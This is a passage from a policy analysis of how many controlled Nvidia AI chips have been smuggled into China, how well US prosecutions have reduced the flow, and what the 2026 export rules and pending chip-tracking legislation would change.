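The pair also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers on one of the sites who gave their stock, those selling servers had an average of about 1,200 chips and those selling cards about 400. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives nearly 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist warned that some listings were probably fake and that bigger deals were unlikely to appear online. They treated the search mainly as evidence that an illegal supply existed, and it can't support a much stronger conclusion.

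*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, extends the count to 2025. It adds 312,000 H100-equivalents from its own simulation of 2025 to CNAS's 140,000 for 2024, for a total of about 452,000, with a 90 percent interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk counts each 2024 chip as one H100, but Epoch AI notes that about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s. Adjusting for that would lower the total to about 415,000.

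| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | About 140,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Taken from CNAS | 216,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Most of the difference between the last two comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the newer B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. Epoch AI's total is about 25% higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figure when measured in chips, and almost 50% higher in H100-equivalents.

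All three medians are within a few hundred thousand of each other, but the estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is much less reassuring than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS number for 2024 without recalculating it. Epoch AI also takes its range for the number of dealers in 2024, and most of its assumptions about their sales, from CNAS. Both later estimates rely on the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times report. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the mistake carries over to the other two estimates.

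The ChinaTalk estimate also shows how much one case can change the total. Before the Super Micro charges, its simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The charges raised this to 312,000. Evidence that the servers had stayed in Southeast Asia would lower the estimate again, but an acquittal of Liaw would not necessarily do so, since a jury could decide that he did not know where the servers were going without doubting that they went to China.

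### What trade statistics add

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or detection rates. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Importers in China have little reason to hide the servers from customs, but exporters in Malaysia may have good reason to hide where they are going.

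At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips. That would be a large flow for a single country and is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands. The gap is also much larger than the $13.4 million in shipments that C4ADS identified through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, which supports that group's view that its count was far too low.

But part of the gap may be unrelated to smuggling. The figures include ordinary servers that need no license. Countries also record trade differently. China lists goods by where they were made, while an exporting country may list them by their first destination. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's statistics as Malaysian and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. The data are new, but the analyst, Juniewicz, also wrote Epoch AI's April estimate.

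The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they use, ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. Grunewald's comparison for the Super Micro servers implies at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which would put the total closer to 1.2 million. Both totals exceed the top of Epoch AI's range, about 1.1 million when measured in chips.

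The firm sells the model behind this number, and outsiders cannot check it, but the firm later published some of the supporting trade data. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, and describes this as too high for ordinary machines. That inference is reasonable, since the servers in the Lui case cost about $280,000 each and held older chips. The paper puts the value of this trade at at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips.

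The SemiAnalysis figures do not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's, which stop at the end of 2025. Some of the 2026 trade may have been legal, because the US government was licensing H200s by then. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November, so they could explain only a modest part of that year's trade. If SemiAnalysis is right about 2026, smuggling did not collapse after the 2025 arrests.

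### Smuggled chips in China's total supply

Whether several hundred thousand chips is a lot depends on how many China has from other sources. ChinaTalk estimated four sources of computing power, all in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
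| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total is about 2.8 million. Smuggled chips make up 16 percent of that total and a quarter of the chips physically in China. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 would raise the second share to about a third, and using the ends of Epoch AI's interval would make it 18 percent or 54 percent. Smuggling could therefore be a secondary source of chips for China or its largest one.

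On the same basis, the 144,500 H100-equivalents in the five US cases would be about 10 percent of the chips in China if nobody had smuggled any others. Nearly all of them come from the Super Micro case. Gatekeeper, ALX and Janford together equal about a quarter of one percent of China's lawful and Chinese-made supply.

CNAS estimated a smaller role for smuggling in 2024 alone. In its median estimate, smuggled chips provided 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training models and 6 percent of what it acquired for running them, though the ranges went up to 40 and 30 percent. B200s had not yet begun arriving in large numbers that year, and China could still buy the H20 freely.

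These shares are rough, partly because the unit undercounts some chips' usefulness for some tasks. Lawful imports include about 1.5 million H20s, each counted as only 0.15 of an H100. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Counting H20s by their performance on that task would make the lawful supply much larger and the smuggled share smaller. For training, smuggled B200s could matter more than their share of the total, because Huawei's chips may not perform as well as their specifications. But Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so some may be out of order or hard to use in large clusters.

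The amount of rented computing power is even less certain than the amount of smuggling, and some chips could be counted in both rows. Megaspeed's servers, for instance, count as rented if Chinese customers used them while they were in Southeast Asian data centers and as smuggled if they went to China, but a server cannot have been in both places at once.

ChinaTalk made a second estimate from the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two methods agreed on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. This agreement makes the total more credible but is little evidence of how much was smuggled, because the models would need the same computing power whether their developers smuggled the chips or rented them.

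Nvidia sees the scale very differently. When reporters asked about B300s in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, it called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This could be a fair description of Nvidia's own business, since Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. But Nvidia also said smuggling was a non-factor, which is much harder to defend if those chips make up a third of the supply inside China.

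Smuggled chips would not be enough for China to catch up with the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Closing the gap with the largest American cloud companies would take millions of chips, and smuggling is unlikely to supply that many, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. One Chinese company with 50,000 smuggled B200s could still train a much stronger model than it otherwise would, so the national total is an imperfect measure of the harm smuggling does.

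### Moolenaar's range

Moolenaar gave no source or period for his range of "tens of thousands" to "several hundred thousand" chips. His wording is close to the CNAS estimate of "anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips". If he was using that estimate, his figures covered only 2024 and left out the year of the Super Micro shipments. Epoch AI's estimate appeared 13 days after he spoke, so he could not have used it.

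His range holds up fairly well as an estimate of all smuggling through 2025. He was counting chips, and Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips fits his "several hundred thousand". His low end, "tens of thousands", looks too cautious, since Epoch AI's interval starts at 211,000 chips. The five US cases involve about 20,000 exported chips even on the narrowest reading of the charges, which counts the Super Micro case at just $510 million in shipments. "Tens of thousands" would therefore be right only if prosecutors and journalists had already found most of the smuggling, or if the largest allegations were badly wrong.

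The high end may also be too low, since the same interval extends to about 1.1 million. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts would also be more than Moolenaar allowed for, but it came out seven months after the hearing and probably includes chips that reached China in 2026.

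## Whether prosecutions reduce the flow

Prosecutions reduce smuggling directly when agents seize chips, and more widely if they deter others. There is good evidence that seizures reduce smuggling, but very little evidence of deterrence. In the five US cases, agents seized or stopped roughly 8 percent of the goods by value, and even in the fastest case almost eleven months passed between the first dated shipment and the charges. The trade appears to have continued through 2026. The US government has responded mainly by trying to stop diversion earlier, through a licensing rule in November and two bills that Congress had not yet passed in early December.

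### What enforcement has stopped

Operation Gatekeeper is the best example of enforcement working, since half or more of the chips Hsu agreed to buy may never have shipped. In the Janford case, agents stopped the two exports that contained the best chips. Taiwanese customs stopped a larger share, 56 of the 130 servers in that case.

Sellers can also stop an order before any chips ship. The failed Thailand order was worth about $170 million, more than three times the value of everything agents seized in Gatekeeper, and stopping it cost the government nothing.

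Arrests of people who are hard to replace may matter more than seizures. Smugglers can find another freight forwarder or register another shell company within weeks, but they would struggle to find another co-founder of a server maker who could get holds on shipments lifted, as prosecutors say Liaw did.

The threat of inspection also makes smuggling more expensive. The Super Micro defendants allegedly needed thousands of replicas and about 100 workers to get through one audit, and the Gatekeeper group paid a crew to change labels. Those costs are small compared with orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but every extra helper could become a witness, as one of Yuan's employees did.

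### What left before the charges

On the narrowest reading of the charges, about $590 million worth of chips and servers left the country in the five cases, including $510 million for Super Micro, about $40 million each for Gatekeeper and ALX, and a small amount for Janford. Agents seized or stopped about $53 million, including some cash, or about 8 percent of the combined total. If prosecutors are right that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, the share intercepted could be below 4 percent. Counting the Thailand order as an enforcement success would raise the 8 percent to a little over a quarter.

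The delays were long in every case, including Greg Lui's, which prosecutors brought after the April hearing.

| Case | First dated shipment | Charges public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Greg Lui | Early 2024, though shipments allegedly began in 2023 | October 2026 | About 32 months |
| Thailand orders | None; first order in October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months from the order |
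| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 months |
| Operation Gatekeeper | November 2024 | December 2025 | 13 months |
| Super Micro | Late April 2025 | March 2026 | 11 months |

The Super Micro figure understates the delay because it counts from that spring's shipments, the only ones prosecutors have dated. Measured from the start of the alleged scheme, the delay was about 29 months. Nvidia released the H100 two years after the A100, so a delay that long gives a buyer time to get most of the useful life out of a smuggled chip before anyone is charged.

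However, authorities can disrupt a smuggling ring before they charge anyone. Agents were seizing Gatekeeper chips ten months before the case became public, and investigators often stay quiet to collect evidence against more people. The delay before charges therefore better measures how long other smugglers went without a warning than how long a ring operated undisturbed.

Earlier action would have required someone to notice the diversion, and the replicas at Company-1 show how hard that can be.

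### Gains and risks for a smuggler

At the low end of Epoch AI's estimated markup, a smuggling ring that buys $10 million worth of servers can sell them in China for $15 million. Each successful shipment earns it $5 million and each seizure costs it $10 million, so it loses money only if agents seize more than one shipment in three. At the high end, where the servers sell for double what the ring paid, it loses money only if agents seize more than half. The 8 percent intercepted in the known cases is far below either level, and the rate for all smuggling must be lower because the total includes undetected shipments, none of which were seized.

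This leaves out bribes, freight and brokers' fees, which would lower the break-even point. It also assumes the ring bears the loss. In Gatekeeper, the Hong Kong logistics company wired Hsu the money for his deposit in advance, so a seizure could cost the buyer more than it would cost Hsu.

The calculation also leaves out prison, the main thing a prosecution adds. The most serious charge in these cases carries up to 20 years, but the only reported sentence, probably in the ALX case, was a year and a day. That is a light penalty for exports worth tens of millions of dollars. It may not predict later sentences, because the defendant had pleaded guilty in one of the smaller cases. Sun's sentence, due in September 2027, will be better evidence of the penalty for taking part in a large one.

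The risk of prosecution also falls mostly on people in the United States. Hsu, Lui and the ALX defendants lived there and could be arrested. Chang was still beyond the reach of US authorities seven months after his indictment, and no Chinese customer has been charged in any of the US cases. Buyers who risk only money can offer the next broker a larger share.

There is some direct evidence that bad news alone did not deter people. The $510 million in alleged Super Micro shipments came after Singapore's arrests of February 2025 and after the Company-1 executive's worried message to Liaw. The messages suggest that the May 13 deadline was what changed the defendants' behavior, by making them ship faster.

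### The trade after the arrests

US arrests began in August 2025. If they had greatly reduced smuggling, a drop should have been visible by 2026, but the limited evidence suggests there was none. Taiwanese prosecutors say 74 servers with B300s reached China. SemiAnalysis valued the suspicious server trade through Malaysia and Indonesia at about $11 billion in 2026. Mollman reported that Jensen Huang used the present tense when he acknowledged the smuggling in December.

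None of this evidence measures a trend in smuggling, because Huang gave no quantity, some of the $11 billion may be lawful trade, and the Taiwanese case involves only one group. Even if smuggling grew, the arrests may have slowed its growth. Demand for computing power rose quickly over the same period, and no one can observe how much smuggling there would have been without the prosecutions.

Prices could help show whether prosecutions reduce smuggling, but Epoch AI's markup is a single estimate, not a comparison of prices before and after the arrests. Even with prices for both periods, a fall in the price of H200s in China might mean that smugglers were bringing in more of them, or that buyers expected to get them lawfully under the January 2026 rule. A rise might reflect enforcement or more demand. The clearest test would take a chip that nobody can lawfully sell to China, such as the B200,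 and compare its price there with its price elsewhere in the same months. If that gap widened while the number of chips on offer fell, enforcement would be the most likely explanation.

### What BIS has to work with

Burnham gives a figure of $122 million for export control enforcement in 2025. That is less than a quarter of the value of three weeks of alleged Super Micro shipments and less than half of the penalty BIS imposed on Applied Materials.

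If enforcement spending rose at the same rate as the rest of the BIS budget, it would have reached about $150 million under the Senate's 23 percent increase and about $216 million under the 77 percent increase the House supported. The administration had requested the larger increase mostly for enforcement, according to remarks by Huizenga published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Huizenga called the Senate's increase "a good start".

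More money would help most with work that has to be done in person. A second, unannounced visit to Company-1 a week after the December 2025 inspection would have required more staff and the local government's cooperation, but it would have been a cheap way to catch the alleged fraud.

### Measures that act before or after the sale

Since November 2026, most of the new proposals have tried to close gaps that prosecutors can deal with only after the chips have gone.

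| Measure | Weakness it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule: licenses for five countries | Sellers could ship to a declared buyer in Southeast Asia without government permission | In force since November 19 |
| Commerce rule: remote access | Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy | In force since November 19 |
| Chip Security Act | After delivery, nobody could reliably tell where a chip was | Not law; congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defense bill |
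| AI OVERWATCH Act | An administration could loosen the controls on its own | Not law; same bill |
| Nvidia's tracking requirement | Same as the Chip Security Act | Announced November 30, with no start date |

### The November rule

The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department filed the rule on November 16, the day Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. The rule took effect three days later. Moving that quickly was probably wise, because the January 2025 rule gave exporters almost four months' notice, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly used that time. The department is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the new rule.

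An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. The department cited the risk of diversion, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the transaction.

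This addresses the weakness most of the schemes exploited, which was that sellers relied on what the declared buyer told them. Before any servers ship, BIS can now ask why a company needs so many and where it will put them. Company-1 allegedly lacked the space for what it bought. An official comparing several applications might have noticed that sooner than a salesperson trying to meet a sales target.

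But BIS will often have to judge the same documents that deceived the sellers, and false leases may deceive its officials too. Smugglers can also change their route. In the Taiwanese case, the eight servers that went through Japan would not have needed a license under the new country list. The rule also leaves open the gap for sales inside the United States, which McGuire said still existed in December. Hsu's first order and much of the Janford trade began as domestic sales.

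The second part of the rule covers renting. An exporter needs a license for any destination if it knows the chips will be used in a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to decide which chips to control. About 760 H100s, or fewer than 100 eight-chip servers, would reach it. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be roughly a hundred times the threshold.

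Morrison Foerster points out that the threshold applies across linked data centers, so operators will find it harder to avoid by splitting a customer's work among several sites. It also covers chips already abroad if an operator later turns them over to Chinese customers. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or risk being cut off from future exports. The firm considers some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

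The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips made in Taiwan or South Korea under another firm's name. Huawei obtained its components from TSMC this way, in what Huizenga has called the worst export control violation in American history.

Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Singapore said it was discussing the details with US authorities and did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws. Days before the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad before Washington tightened restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*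 (2026).

The rule covers chips in American data centers less fully, since renting them out does not involve exporting them. In June, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a bill that would make US cloud companies check who their customers are (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, 2026).

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that have already reached a declared buyer. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies, and location signals from the chips.

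The last of these is the strongest. A server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. The replicas at Company-1 could not have replied. A smuggler could keep real chips offline, but if thousands stopped replying soon after delivery, BIS would have a reason to visit.

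The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, replied in November that Nvidia's own representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

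Nvidia's later actions are better evidence than Foster's memory. On November 30, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use its free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia can hardly call all tracking infeasible if it can require this of its customers. The requirement is narrower than the bill, though. It might have covered Megaspeed, but it would not have covered a buyer like Janford, which never claimed to run a cloud business.

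A more specific objection concerns the accuracy of location verification. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best. That would not identify a warehouse, but it would show whether a chip was in Bangkok or Shenzhen, which are more than 1,000 miles apart, and that is the question that matters for smuggling.

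The bill's flexibility may be a bigger problem. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals, and that the bill does not require the audits to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording is in the bill, and the staged warehouses in the Super Micro case support the criticism.

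### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly restrict lawful sales. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Smuggling Blackwells is already illegal, so the ban would do little to stop it directly. It could make prosecutions easier, because a statutory ban would be harder to reverse than the policy on H200 chips, and the change in that policy has complicated the Gatekeeper trial.

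*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the bill's provisions. Warren responded that corporate profits could override national security. By the December hearing, Nvidia's opposition seemed to have weakened. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the bill, complained that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against him and now said it supported the bill. Nvidia has less to lose than before because it has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200s there.

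In July, lawmakers moved to add both bills, and a third on chipmaking machines, to the annual defense bill. Beijing objected that month, calling the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so measures included in it are likely to pass. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. On December 5, McGuire expected Congress to pass all three by the end of the year. Even then, if the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the Commerce Department might not require any chip to report its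 location until late 2027.
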